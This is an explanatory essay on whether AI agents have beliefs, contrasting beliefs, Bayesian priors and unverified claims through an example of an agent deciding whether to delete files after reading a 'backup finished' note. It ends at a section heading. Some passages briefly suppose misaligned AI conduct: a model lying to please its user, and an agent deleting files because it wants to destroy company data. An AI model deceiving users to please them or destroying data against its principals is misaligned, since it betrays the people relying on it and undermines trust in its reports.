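# Whether AI Agents Have Beliefs, and How Beliefs Differ from Priors and Unverified Claims

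## What are agents, beliefs, priors and claims?

An AI agent is a language model that runs inside software which can act on the model's output. When the model writes a request to open a file, run a program or send a message, the software carries out the request and returns the result to the model as text. People who build and use agents often say that an agent "believes" a file is safe to delete or "thinks" a test has passed. Philosophers have long disagreed about what it takes to believe something, and some now disagree about whether language models do. The question also matters to engineers, because the sentence "the agent believed the backup was complete" in an incident report could describe three different things. The agent may have concluded that the backup was complete and relied on that conclusion. It may only have learned in training to expect backups to work. Or it may have opened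 a file that contained the words "backup complete".

### How an agent works

A language model takes a piece of text and computes what is likely to come next. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, use the example "The cat sat on the". The model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could follow, including "mat", "banana" and "aardvark". To do this, it converts each token of the input into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers. In each layer, a token's list takes in information from the tokens before it, so the list for "sat" can record that "cat" came just before. After the last layer, the model turns the last token's list into probabilities for the next token. A program then picks a fairly probable token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete.

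Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input. In the first phase, the model receives the opening of an existing text and computes probabilities for the next token. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly so that the actual next token would have received a higher probability. For example, if the text is the first sentence of *Anna Karenina* up to "unhappy in its own", the adjustment raises the probability of "way". In the second phase, people or other AI systems rate the model's responses, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make the kinds of response that earned high ratings more likely. After that, the weights normally stay fixed while people use the model. Its activations, the temporary numbers it computes as it processes a particular text, change from moment to moment.

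A model's context is the text available to it at a given moment. For an agent, this includes its instructions, the user's messages, the contents of files it has opened, tool results and its own earlier output. General knowledge about backups can come from the weights, but information about last night's backup on a particular server can only come from the context.

A model by itself only produces text. *Personal Systems* (2026), a practitioner's blog post about agents that help people manage their own information, describes an agent as a model inside a "runtime", meaning the surrounding software. In a tool call, the model writes a command as text, such as ReadFile(README.html). The runtime detects the command, executes it for the model and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there.

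An agent loses its context when a session ends. Many agents therefore write notes to a file, which the software copies into the context of the next session. These notes work as a kind of memory, but the agent in the later session doesn't remember writing them or what prompted them. Unless someone recorded those details, each note is just one more piece of text in the context.

### Belief and degree of belief

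The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes belief, as philosophers of mind use the term, as roughly the attitude people have whenever they take something to be the case. A belief need not involve reflection or deep conviction. For example, people believe that they have heads and that there is a coffee mug on the desk. Adults are actively thinking about only a few of their beliefs at any one time.

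The object of a belief is a proposition, which is what a sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" are different sentences that express one proposition. People can take different attitudes to the same proposition. One person hopes that the backup finished, another doubts it, and a third believes it. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, distinguish believing from other attitudes by its role in action, since someone who believes a proposition is typically disposed to act as if it were true. Their example is Sydney, who walks to the fridge because she wants a beer and thinks there is one inside.

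Everyday usage is messier. Mandelbaum and Ballarini point out that "I believe that" can signal a faith-like conviction in English or, almost the reverse, that the speaker is unsure. In *Evidence for Multiple Kinds of Belief in Theory of Mind*, Vesga, Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo (2025) report three studies with 1,843 American adults, which found that people distinguish beliefs that mainly serve to track the truth from beliefs that serve other ends, such as signalling loyalty to a group. The engineer who writes that an agent believed the backup was complete presumably means the truth-tracking kind. A belief in this sense is the state of taking a proposition to be true. Theories of belief differ over what a creature or a machine must have, or do, to be in that state.

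Beliefs also seem to vary in strength. A person may be nearly certain that she is eating a tomato, fairly confident that her son is at school and only inclined to think that Stalin was once a Tsarist mole. Philosophers represent this strength as a degree of belief, or credence, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). They usually explain what the number means in terms of betting. If someone thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed, her degree of belief that it is open is 0.75, and she should pay up to 75 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it is open.

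A person's willingness to bet does not always match her degree of belief, however. She may refuse a good bet on something she is very sure of because she hates the anxiety of gambling. A high degree of belief does not always amount to plain belief, either. Someone with one ticket in a huge fair lottery might have a degree of belief of 0.9999 that the ticket will lose and still reasonably regard the matter as open. The same person may simply believe that her son is at school, with a lower degree of belief. So knowing precisely how probable an agent takes something to be would not be enough to tell whether the agent believes it.

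### Priors, posteriors and a backup

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out the standard account of how degrees of belief should respond to evidence. A prior is a person's degree of belief before taking a piece of evidence into account, and a posterior is their degree of belief afterwards. If exactly one of a set of possibilities must be true, the degrees of belief in them should add up to 1. When evidence arrives, the degree of belief in every possibility that conflicts with it should drop to 0, and the others should grow by a common factor so that the total is 1 again.

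Suppose an agent's job is to free up disk space on a server. It is allowed to delete a folder of old files if last night's backup finished, because then a copy exists elsewhere. Training has inclined the model to expect that backups finish, and a note from an earlier session reads "Nightly backup finished." The agent also has a tool that could query the backup system directly, but it has not used it yet.

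Suppose, for illustration, that the agent's degree of belief that the backup finished is 0.90 before it reads the note, and that a note like this one turns up with probability 0.98 if the backup finished and 0.30 if it did not. A false note could easily arise if the earlier session started the backup, saw no error and wrote "finished" without waiting for the end. These figures give the probabilities of four cases, since the backup either finished or did not, and in each case the note either turned up or did not.

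| | Note reads "finished" | No such note |
|---|---|---|
| Backup finished | 0.90 × 0.98 = 0.882 | 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.018 |
| Backup did not finish | 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.030 | 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.070 |

The agent finds the note, so the right-hand column drops to 0. What remains adds up to 0.912, and dividing by that total brings the sum back to 1. The posterior is

P(finished | note) = 0.882 / (0.882 + 0.030) ≈ 0.967.

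This is Bayes' rule. In general form, for a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) P(H) / [P(E | H) P(H) + P(E | not-H) P(not-H)].

The note raises the probability that the backup finished only from 0.90 to about 0.967, even though it states flatly that the backup finished, because the same note also appears on 0.30 of the nights when the backup fails. The absence of a note would have been far more informative. By the same arithmetic, it would have lowered the probability to 0.018 / 0.088, or about 0.20.

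The result also depends on the prior. With a prior of 0.50, the same note would yield only about 0.77. The two rules do not determine which prior is right. Philosophers call this the problem of the priors. Subjective Bayesians allow any prior that is consistent with the laws of probability. Objective Bayesians also require the prior to be free from bias, which many of them take to mean spreading degrees of belief evenly unless there is a reason not to. An agent with a long and accurate record of this server's backups would have such a reason. A general inclination from training is a weaker reason, because a model can learn from how people write about backups without learning how often this server's backups fail. A probability is a prior only relative to new evidence, so if the agent now queries the backup system, 0.967 becomes the prior for whatever the query returns.

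The 0.90 in this arithmetic is an assumption, so the arithmetic does not show that the agent has a degree of belief. A language model computes probabilities of tokens. It may give "finished" a probability of 0.90 as the next word after "Last night's backup", but that figure depends on the phrasing of the sentence and on how such sentences usually continue. It is a separate question whether anything in the model or its behaviour amounts to a degree of belief about the backup itself.

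A posterior of 0.967 also doesn't settle whether the agent should delete the files. On these figures, about one time in thirty no complete backup exists and the deletion destroys the only copy. If a query is reliable and takes a second of computing time, the agent should run it whenever losing the files would be more than about thirty times as bad as spending that second, which is true of most files. The stakes are a reason to check, even though they are not evidence about whether the backup finished.

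### Acceptance and assertion

Considerations like these led some philosophers to separate believing a proposition from accepting it, that is, treating it as settled for a particular task. Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argued that belief is not the only attitude that guides action, and that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept something in one context and not in another. In one of his examples, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, a person believes that a ladder is stable but does not accept that it is until she has checked, because a fall would be serious. Similarly, a careful system administrator could believe that the backup finished and still check before deleting anything.

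A person can also accept something without believing it. Lennertz (2022), in *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance*, recounts another of Bratman's cases, in which a builder receives a price range from each subcontractor and plans as if every cost will fall at the top of its range. This is a safe assumption for drawing up a budget, and the builder need not believe it. Bratman draws four contrasts from such cases. A belief does not vary with the task, aims at truth, cannot normally be adopted at will, and ought to fit with the person's other beliefs. What someone accepts can reasonably vary between tasks, can depend on practical consequences and convenience, can be a matter of choice, and need not fit with what the same person accepts elsewhere.

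The philosopher Jonathan Cohen drew a different distinction, between belief and acceptance. As Dellsén explains in *Deductive Cogency, Understanding, and Acceptance*, Cohen took belief to be a disposition to feel that a proposition is true, and acceptance to be a policy of using it as a premise in deciding what to do or think, whatever one feels. A defence lawyer can accept that her client is innocent for the purposes of the trial without believing it. Cohen's definition of belief would be hard for an agent to meet because it requires feelings, which acceptance does not. But Dellsén stresses that a person who merely happens to act as if a proposition were true has not accepted it. She has to be committed to treating it as true whenever it bears on what she is deciding in that context. By this standard, a single deletion would not show that an agent had accepted that the backup finished. We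 would want to see it rely on the same premise in the rest of the job, for example when it chooses which other folders are safe to remove.

An assertion, by contrast, is the act of claiming that something is the case, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion*. People usually take a sincere assertion as a sign of belief, but Cohen's *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992) raises the question of whether assertions express what speakers believe or only what they accept. An obvious example of mere acceptance is a lawyer telling the jury that her client is innocent.

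### Belief, learned tendency and claim

A claim is a statement in the agent's context, whoever made it and whether or not it is true. For example, the line "Nightly backup finished." is a claim, whether a colleague wrote it after watching the backup complete or a script prints it every morning regardless. Text that a tool returns is also a claim, as are the agent's own earlier sentences once they are in the context. A claim is unverified until the agent or someone else has checked it against something independent of its source. A query to the backup system could verify the note, but rereading it or finding a summary that an earlier session copied from it does not. *Personal Systems* calls the text in an agent's context "claims" because the agent may or may not act on it.

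The model's tendency to expect backups to finish is learned, meaning it is a regularity in what the model writes or does that comes from its weights. It existed before the note and would remain if someone deleted the note. If someone replaced the model, the claim would stay in the file, but the tendency might change. Some people call such tendencies "priors", and *Personal Systems* proposes that agents have priors and no beliefs. This use of the word is looser than in Bayes' rule, where a prior is already a degree of belief.

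To believe that last night's backup finished would be to take that as true. An agent can have the claim without the belief, since it can quote the note in a summary and add that nobody has confirmed it. The tendency doesn't guarantee the belief either, because a model may readily continue "Nightly backups usually" with "finish" and have no view about this server.

Suppose the agent now runs the query, and the backup system returns an error showing that the disk filled up and the backup stopped. The note still reads "finished", and the weights are unchanged, as is whatever general expectation about backups they produce. But if the agent believed that last night's backup finished, that belief should change, and the change should affect what the agent does with the old files.

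## What would make an AI agent a believer?

Most philosophers would accept that a belief about the backup should respond to evidence and affect what the agent does. They disagree about what else must be true of the agent. Representationalists look for an internal state that stands for the fact that the backup finished. Interpretationists ask whether attributing the belief is the best way to explain what the agent does. Dispositionalists identify the belief with a broad pattern in how the agent acts and reacts, and some of them include conscious experience in that pattern. A few philosophers think we can find out whether the system has beliefs by talking to it, without any theory.

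### Representationalism and its five conditions

Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske defended representationalism, the view that to believe something is to have an internal state that represents it and plays the right part in producing behaviour. In a language model, the obvious candidates for such states are its activations. Goldstein and Levinstein argued that language models meet five conditions that various philosophers have placed on representation.

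One condition is that the state must carry information about what it represents, as smoke carries information about fire. Dretske took this to mean that, given suitable background conditions, the state makes the fact certain. Others require only that it make the fact more probable. Researchers look for this information with a probe, a small classifier trained to detect a property from a model's activations. In Goldstein and Levinstein's main example, Li and colleagues trained a model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3", with no description of the board or the rules. Probes could still classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7%.

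A probe can also find information that the model never uses. Othello-GPT's activations might record only the list of moves, and a probe that had learned the rules could compute the board from that list. Fodor's requirement that representations have causal powers excludes such cases. To test whether Othello-GPT met it, the researchers edited the activations that the probe relied on so that a square appeared to change colour, and the model's predicted moves changed accordingly. The same method works for grammar. After "I ate these", a model should give "apples" a higher probability than "apple". If changing its representation of "these" from plural to singular makes "apple" the likelier word, the model was using that representation.

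Fodor also required representations to affect behaviour as ordinary reasoning would. Someone who thinks that the backup finished and that it covered a certain folder should conclude that she can recover the folder. The evidence on this requirement is more mixed. Musker and Pavlick gave GPT-4 stories about someone who ties cloth to a stick to wipe up a spill, and asked whether the result was a mop. Like people in an earlier study, GPT-4 gave more weight to the object's structure and use than to its maker's purpose. Shai and colleagues trained models on sequences from processes with hidden states, and found that the activations encoded how probable each hidden state was, given the sequence so far. None of the other evidence comes much closer to showing an internal degree of belief. But some researchers think that Othello-GPT picks its moves with thousands of narrow rules rather than a few general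 principles, and some models that handle "A is B" have failed with "B is A". Goldstein and Levinstein grant that there may be no fact about exactly how closely a system must approximate ordinary reasoning to have beliefs.

According to structural theories, a representation must mirror the structure of what it represents, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3, a text-only model, grids of zeros containing a single 1, with a few examples naming the 1's direction. After examples of only north and east, GPT-3 could also name south and west, and it adapted when the researchers rotated the grids. Given examples of reds, it could also match numerical colour codes to blues. But structure alone can't determine what a state represents, because different sets of things can have the same structure.

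The remaining condition concerns a state's history. Toads have perceptual states that respond to small, dark, moving objects, and natural selection favoured those states because they helped toads catch flies. Teleosemantic theories explain what a state represents by what it was selected to do. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is also a kind of selection, since it favours weights that reduce prediction error. They don't think it matters that mutations are random and adjustments in training are not.

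This condition explains how a representation can be wrong. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, use the example of a frog whose neural state responds to flies and occasionally to bees. If the state represented whatever causes it, it would mean "fly or bee" and could never be wrong. But if its function is to detect flies, it is wrong when a bee triggers it. Millière and Buckner are also more cautious about what training selects for. Training a model to predict the next token rewards states that keep track of grammar, but it isn't obvious that it gives any state the function of tracking the world. Mollo and Millière argue that later training on human preferences can give states that function because it rewards factual accuracy. If so, a model's states may be connected to servers and backups largely because of that later phase.

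Millière and Buckner describe a test for misrepresentation that a representationalist could adapt to the backup. In their example, a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. Researchers check whether a probe reads the subject as plural, then edit the activations to singular and see whether the model writes a singular verb. Now suppose the backup failed, but the agent has read only the note and is about to delete the files. A probe reads its activations as "finished", and researchers change only that state to "not finished". If the agent now keeps the files, an internal state was misrepresenting the backup, and that mistake was leading the agent to delete them. If it still deletes them, either the probe found the wrong state or something else was responsible.

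Philosophers distinguish a person's stored beliefs from those active at the moment. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a model's weights would hold its stored beliefs and its activations would hold its active ones. A belief about last night's backup would have to be active, and the model would form it again from its context each time it ran.

### Why representation is not enough

Goldstein and Levinstein still do not conclude that language models have beliefs. A belief has to combine with desires to produce action, and they think it is an open question whether models have stable enough dispositions to act. They worry most that a small change in the wording of a question can change a model's behaviour a great deal. If the agent treats the backup as finished when the user asks "Can we delete these?" but as doubtful when the user asks "Should we keep these?", it may well have a state that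 represents the backup, but that state does not reliably guide what it does.

They consider two replies. Perhaps each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, so the answers vary between agents rather than within one. Or perhaps the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says what it does not believe, so the inconsistency is evidence of lying rather than of a lack of beliefs. The first reply wouldn't help if the two questions about the backup came in the same conversation. The second would need independent evidence of what the model believes, because without it the reply could explain away any inconsistency.

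Agents that write software are stronger candidates for having beliefs than chatbots are. They break a large goal into smaller ones, write code across several files, run tests and try something else when a plan fails. It is natural to describe them as having beliefs about the state of the code. Goldstein and Levinstein still have three reservations: the agent gets its goals from a user's instructions, it starts each session from scratch, and its training may have left it with a mix of competing tendencies.

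In the backup case, the first two reservations don't seem very serious. Employees also act on goals their employers set, and the agent's belief about last night's backup only has to last until the job is over. The patchwork is a bigger problem. If the agent is cautious under one wording and eager to finish the job under another, no single set of beliefs and desires explains what it does. Goldstein and Levinstein expect the question to be easier for representationalists than for interpretationists, because researchers can inspect everything inside a model.

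### Interpretationism

Interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson hold that a system has beliefs and desires if it behaves in sufficiently complex ways and beliefs and desires best explain that behaviour. On this view, its internal workings are not directly relevant.

On this view, beliefs and desires have to be attributed together. Robert Stalnaker holds that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it and one's other beliefs were true. A single action therefore shows very little about what an agent believes. An agent might delete old files because it wants to free up space and believes that the backup has finished, or because it wants to destroy the company's data and believes that the backup has failed.

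To choose between explanations, an interpreter has to compare their predictions. Suppose she attributes to the agent a desire to free up space without losing data and a belief that the backup finished. She can then predict that it will delete the folder, tell the user that the files are recoverable, look in last night's backup if someone asks for one of them, and stop if it learns that the backup failed. A rival explanation is that the agent deletes files whenever the word "finished" appears in a note. Both explanations predict the deletion, but their predictions differ if the note reads "completed without errors" or "has not finished", or if the context also contains an error from the backup system. If the agent deletes the files after reading "has not finished", the attribution has failed. If the first set of predictions keeps coming true and the rival needs a new exception for every case,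 the belief is the better explanation, and an interpretationist needs nothing more to conclude that the agent has it.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that producing only text does not rule out having beliefs, because we can imagine a person whose only actions were text-based, and that person could certainly have beliefs. The objection that a text-only system does not act is even weaker when applied to an agent whose text can carry out operations such as deleting a folder.

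A more serious objection, which DeVita makes in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, is that interpretationism ascribes mental states to artificial systems too readily. If a five-line script deletes a folder whenever it finds the word "finished", we could describe it as believing that the backup finished. An interpretationist can answer that this description is unnecessary, because anyone who reads the five lines can predict everything the script will do. Nobody can predict an agent's behaviour by reading billions of weights, so describing the agent as having beliefs is useful. But this answer makes the agent's beliefs depend partly on what other explanations are available to us, which critics may find strange.

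### Schwitzgebel's belief*

Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, also denies that belief depends on what goes on deep inside a system. He compares beliefs to personality traits. To be an extravert is to act, feel and think in certain characteristic ways, and any creature with that whole pattern would be an extravert whatever its brain was like. Similarly, to believe that plaid dungarees are hideous is to tend to say so when asked, refuse to wear them, feel revolted by them, think less of a friend's taste for buying them, and so on. These tendencies hold other things being equal, so someone with this belief may still praise a sensitive friend's new pair, or wear a pair herself to put off an unwanted suitor.

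An example shows why Schwitzgebel leaves out internal structure. Two friends, Trina and Jordan, act, feel and reason about dungarees in exactly the same way but have very different internal architectures. If we said that Trina "believes" dungarees are hideous and Jordan "schmelieves" it, we would want a third word for what the two have in common. That word would be the most useful of the three, since we rarely know anything about a new acquaintance's architecture. Schwitzgebel thinks "believe" meant this all along, or should have.

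Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum object that a scientific account of belief has to describe the underlying architecture. Schwitzgebel replies that this would be a science of belief in humans or mammals, which should not settle in advance what an AI or an alien can believe. His reply is effective against anyone who insists on a human-like architecture, but less so against a representationalist who asks only for some internal state with the right content and effects, because such a state could exist in a system quite unlike a brain.

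For machines, he introduces the term belief*. It covers the behavioural side of belief, along with cognitive dispositions that we can ultimately explain in behavioural terms, and it leaves open whether the machine is conscious. On his account, a language model has the belief* that P if:

- it consistently outputs P, or something to the same effect, when someone asks it directly about P;
- it often does so when P matters to something else it is writing, for example when P supports Q and someone has asked about Q;
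- it rarely outputs the negation of P, or anything that we would read as an admission of ignorance about P if a person had written it, and it rarely denies what plainly follows from P and its other beliefs*;
- when P and its other beliefs* plainly imply Q, and Q matters to what it is about to write, it commonly outputs Q or enters a state that makes it easier to output Q later;
- these dispositions are fairly stable unless new evidence against P turns up.

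The conditions are deliberately vague. Schwitzgebel thinks that the attribution only has to be good enough for the purpose at hand.

Let P be the claim that last night's backup finished. An agent that repeats the note when the user asks about the backup partly meets the first condition. To have the belief*, it would also have to mention the backup when someone asks about recovering a lost file, treat the old files as spare copies when it plans the rest of the job, and continue to do these things until the error arrives. An agent that only reports the note as unconfirmed does not have the belief*.

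These conditions are mostly about text, but Schwitzgebel also considers machines that act. Suppose a nursing robot knows which drawer the pills are in, and someone secretly moves them. At pill time, the robot rolls to the old drawer, finds nothing and asks whether somebody has moved them. It would be natural to say that it thought the pills were there. Likewise, if an administrator removes a completed backup and an agent, unaware of this, deletes the originals, it would be natural to say that the agent thought the backup still existed.

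Schwitzgebel doubted that language models met his conditions in general, citing examples from ChatGPT 4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from around March 2025. ChatGPT sometimes said that waffles were better than eggs and sometimes the reverse. When he asked Claude which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it first said iron, then assigned iron atomic number 27, and finally listed iron as 26 and cobalt as 27. The second example is more telling, because many people have no settled view about waffles and eggs either. He allowed that models were already very stable on common knowledge, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and that the situation was changing fast. Both models are old as of late 2026, so his examples are weak evidence about current agents, though his conditions are still useful.

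### Does belief require consciousness?

The asterisk is there because Schwitzgebel thinks full belief probably involves conscious experience. When we ask what a friend believes, he argues, we want to know what she would do and also what she would inwardly think and feel, such as whether she would be surprised to learn she was wrong, or whether she silently disapproves of our clothes. If someone avoided plaid dungarees and called them hideous but felt secret delight whenever she saw a pair, most of us would hesitate to say she believed they were hideous. If experience matters here, he reasons, it is part of what belief is. A system with no experience would lack an important part of the pattern, and so would at best be an in-between case.

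The argument is stronger for some beliefs than for others. Finding something hideous seems to involve a feeling, while believing that a backup is complete does not. A system administrator can rely on a backup all afternoon without any experience of doing so. Schwitzgebel could answer that she would still feel surprised if she found the backup missing, and that this disposition is part of her belief even if nothing ever triggers it. He also admits that people's intuitions probably differ about whether a being that behaved exactly like a person but had no experiences would have beliefs. He has no strong objection to a purely behavioural account, since we often care much more about what someone will do than about her inner life.

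If Schwitzgebel is right, whether an agent believes anything depends in part on whether it is conscious. He reports a strong scientific consensus that AI systems are not yet conscious in any meaningful way. He expects that consensus to break down, and he does not expect science to resolve the resulting dispute, because every test will rest on assumptions that one side rejects. Meanwhile, people will need to talk about what robots and language models are likely to do. They will say "believes" without the asterisk and eventually use the word to mean what he calls belief*.

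### Quasi-belief

David Chalmers has proposed another term, "quasi-belief", that sets the dispute aside. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers (2026) argues that the language models we interact with are at least quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief that the backup finished if we can interpret its behaviour, under an appropriate scheme of interpretation, as that of something that believes the backup finished. Interpretationists define belief in the same way, but they offer the definition as a theory of what belief is, whereas Chalmers only stipulates what his new word means. A model that quasi-believes something may therefore also really believe it, and the claim that it does not would need a separate argument.

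Quasi-beliefs can still explain behaviour. If the agent quasi-desires to free up space safely and quasi-believes that the backup finished, it will, other things being equal, delete the old files. Chalmers responds to the problem of instability by arguing that interpretation needs only a core of consistency. A model may be consistent enough to have many quasi-beliefs but have none on subjects where its behaviour is erratic.

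Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that we will eventually have to determine whether a language model has a quasi-belief or an actual belief. He points out that even ELIZA, an early chatbot that produced canned replies by simple rules, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about its user. Yet the difference between ELIZA and a language model seems to him one of quality, not degree, and the "quasi-" vocabulary does not capture it.

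Congdon is right that the term "quasi-belief" leaves the original question unanswered, though Chalmers never claimed otherwise. Whether that matters depends on the purpose of asking. An engineer who wants to know why the files disappeared can work with a quasi-belief, because it supports the same predictions as a belief. Someone who wants to know whether an AI system can be harmed may need more. Goldstein and Levinstein note that, on one important view, a being can be harmed only if it has desires that can go unsatisfied, and a defender of that view would presumably want to know whether the desires were real. ELIZA is also a weaker objection to quasi-belief than it seems, because its rules already predict its replies well, so an interpreter gains little by crediting it with desires.

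### Cappelen and Dever's direct argument

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) start from what people observe when they use a chatbot, rather than from a theory of belief. For example, they take it as an observation that when someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and tells them that the capital is Paris. They argue that a system that reliably answers many different questions about a subject correctly knows something about that subject, and that it believes whatever it knows. They also argue that answering is an action, and that actions involve intentions, which in turn involve goals. They conclude with what they call the Whole Hog Thesis, that ChatGPT is a "full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent" with beliefs, desires and plans.

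Cappelen and Dever treat answers as evidence of belief and make no claim about what belief consists of. They insist that this is not functionalism, the theory that to have a mental state is to have a state with a certain causal role. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, we conclude that he is the murderer, and the mere possibility that he is innocent gives us no reason to change our minds. Similarly, the fact that philosophers can imagine a machine that answers questions without having a mind does not show that ChatGPT is such a machine. A sceptic has to name a feature that belief requires and show that language models lack it.

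Someone might accept that Claude correctly named Madrid as the capital of Spain but deny that it knew this. Cappelen and Dever reply that we infer knowledge from correct answers with people too. They argue that school tests would otherwise be pointless, and that without knowledge Claude's long run of correct answers would look like a fluke. Their argument does not show that Claude has knowledge, because information in the weights that fell short of knowledge could also explain the run. A representationalist would want to find out whether the weights hold knowledge or only information of this kind.

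Someone might deny that language models answer questions at all. Cappelen and Dever respond that people are extremely good at telling things with minds from things without them. They would put the success rate well over 99%, since hardly anyone attributes beliefs to a refrigerator or mistakes another person for a machine. The chatbot ELIZA fooled some people, but not for long. In one transcript, a vice-president who didn't know he was talking to ELIZA lost patience after four sentences.

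But this record comes almost entirely from people, animals and ordinary objects. Cappelen and Dever concede in a footnote that if we detect minds by recognising people, we should not expect to be reliable about minds in other things. They answer that we readily attribute mental states to fictional creatures physically unlike us. But an author can stipulate that a fictional creature has a mind, so our accepting this does not show that we could detect one. Language models also learn from text that people wrote, so they would probably sound like believers whether or not they were, a point sceptics emphasise.

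If the agent says that the backup finished when it actually failed, the agent did not know that it finished, so we can't argue from knowledge to belief here. At most, the agent's record of correct answers elsewhere shows that it is the kind of thing that has beliefs, and we would still have to work out whether this was one of them. Cappelen and Dever offer a rough model of how language models form beliefs, which they call "Saying-to-Believing". On this model, ChatGPT believes something because its training has inclined it to say it. For example, it believes that Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia because it tends to continue the relevant text that way. A learned tendency to write that the backup finished would therefore already be a belief. The other theories require more, such as an effect on what the agent deletes.

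They also reject the representationalist's method, because they think finding an internal representation is neither necessary nor sufficient for finding a mental state. People can follow the rules of grammar by using shortcuts that other speakers have corrected over the years, without having the rules in their heads. And when a researcher finds the image that most strongly activates some part of a network and calls that part a detector of dog snouts, it is the researcher who has decided that the image shows a snout. This second point has some force against labelling by eye, but less against the Othello experiments, in which researchers changed an internal state and checked the effect on the model's moves.

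### The same backup under each theory

Three hypothetical agents read the note and delete the old files. The first relies on the backup throughout the job, however the user words the request, and would stop if it saw the error. It has an internal state that tracks whether the backup finished, and when researchers edit that state, the agent keeps the files. The second behaves in exactly the same way, but its behaviour comes from thousands of narrow rules and it has no such state. The third has the state, and editing it affects some of its answers, but whether it relies on the backup depends on how the user words the request. None of the three is conscious. The theories imply roughly the following about whether each agent believes that the backup finished.

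| | Consistent behaviour, internal state | Consistent behaviour, no such state | Internal state, inconsistent behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representationalism | Yes | No | Doubtful |
| Interpretationism | Yes | Yes | No |
| Belief* | Yes | Yes | No |
| Full belief, if it involves consciousness | In-between at best | In-between at best | No |
| Quasi-belief | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cappelen and Dever | Yes | Yes | A believer, but perhaps not about this |

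A representationalist and an interpretationist could agree on everything the second agent would do and everything inside it, and still disagree about whether it believes that the backup finished. Their disagreement would be about the word "believe", and existing usage may not settle it. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) agrees with Cappelen and Dever that traditional philosophical views have anthropomorphic assumptions built in, and Goldstein and Levinstein raise the possibility that there is no determinate fact about how our present concepts apply to language models.

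The representationalist may also suspect that thousands of narrow rules will eventually fail in an untried situation, whereas a single state that tracks the backup would still work there. Engineers can test this prediction by giving the agent notes in unfamiliar formats, unusual kinds of backup and errors it has not encountered before.

The question of which of the three agents a real one most resembles is also about the machine. Engineers can answer part of it by rerunning the job with the note or the request reworded, and researchers with access to the activations can answer more. Consciousness raises one question about the word "belief" and another about the machine. People could settle whether the word should imply experience by agreeing to use an asterisk. But rerunning the job would not reveal whether the agent has any experiences, and there is no agreed test for them.

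## Why do some philosophers deny that language models believe anything?

A sceptic can deny that an agent believed anything even while accepting that it read the note about the backup, relied on it throughout the job and would have stopped at the error. Some sceptical arguments concern how a model produces text and what that text means. Others concern the model's lack of contact with the world, or how readily it changes its answers. Several were made before agents that run commands were common, and they look different when applied to an agent that can query a backup system.

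### The model only predicts text

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, gave an early and careful statement of this argument. Suppose we give a model the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and it replies "Neil Armstrong". In Shanahan's view, what we have really asked is which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of human text. His argument runs roughly as follows:

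- At a fundamental level, all a language model does is predict which words are likely to follow others.
- Knowing which words are likely to follow others is different from knowing that something is the case.
- A system has beliefs only if it can tell truth from falsehood, which requires some way of checking its words against the world.
- So a language model by itself has no beliefs.

A model may "know" that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" without knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. If the two were the same, knowing that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle" would be the same as knowing that twinkle twinkle little, which makes no sense. An encyclopedia contains the fact about Burundi too, and nobody thinks the encyclopedia believes it. Shanahan thought that further training on human ratings changed little, because we would then be asking which likely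 words the raters would approve of.

The best reply is that training a model to predict the next word does not determine what it learns in order to do so. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that some grasp of physics would help a model predict the words of a physics textbook. They also cite an experiment in which Nanda and colleagues trained a model on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. At first the model got every training example right but did badly on new ones, so it had evidently memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it had learned a general method that also worked on new examples, and it then lost the memorised answers. Othello-GPT also went beyond its training data. Every game of Othello opens with one of four moves, and when the researchers left all the games with one of these openings out of the training data, the model did equally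 well on them.

Shanahan had anticipated this reply. He accepted that training might produce mechanisms that deserve a higher-level description, but argued that they could not be sensitive to truth because the model has no access to anything outside its text. His argument therefore depends less on prediction than on this lack of access, and a larger system built around the model may have that access.

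In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Murray Shanahan clarifies that his earlier claim was about when the word "belief" is appropriate. He rejects the reading that a model cannot have beliefs because it is "just" a next-token predictor. He says the word was originally used for people and animals that find things out and change what they do as a result. If we ask a friend whether a pot is full of water, she can walk over, look and tell us, but a simple chatbot cannot. He thinks we need less caution about the word as systems gain the ability to see, retrieve web pages, run code or control a body.

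An agent that queries the backup system and reports that the disk filled up has checked, much as a person does by looking in the pot. By Shanahan's standard, this makes it a better candidate for belief than the chatbots he discussed in 2022. He would still stress how unlike people such systems are. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) responds to that kind of worry by comparing models with animals. We can say that a dog believes something without assuming that its belief is exactly like ours.

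### The model has no contact with the world

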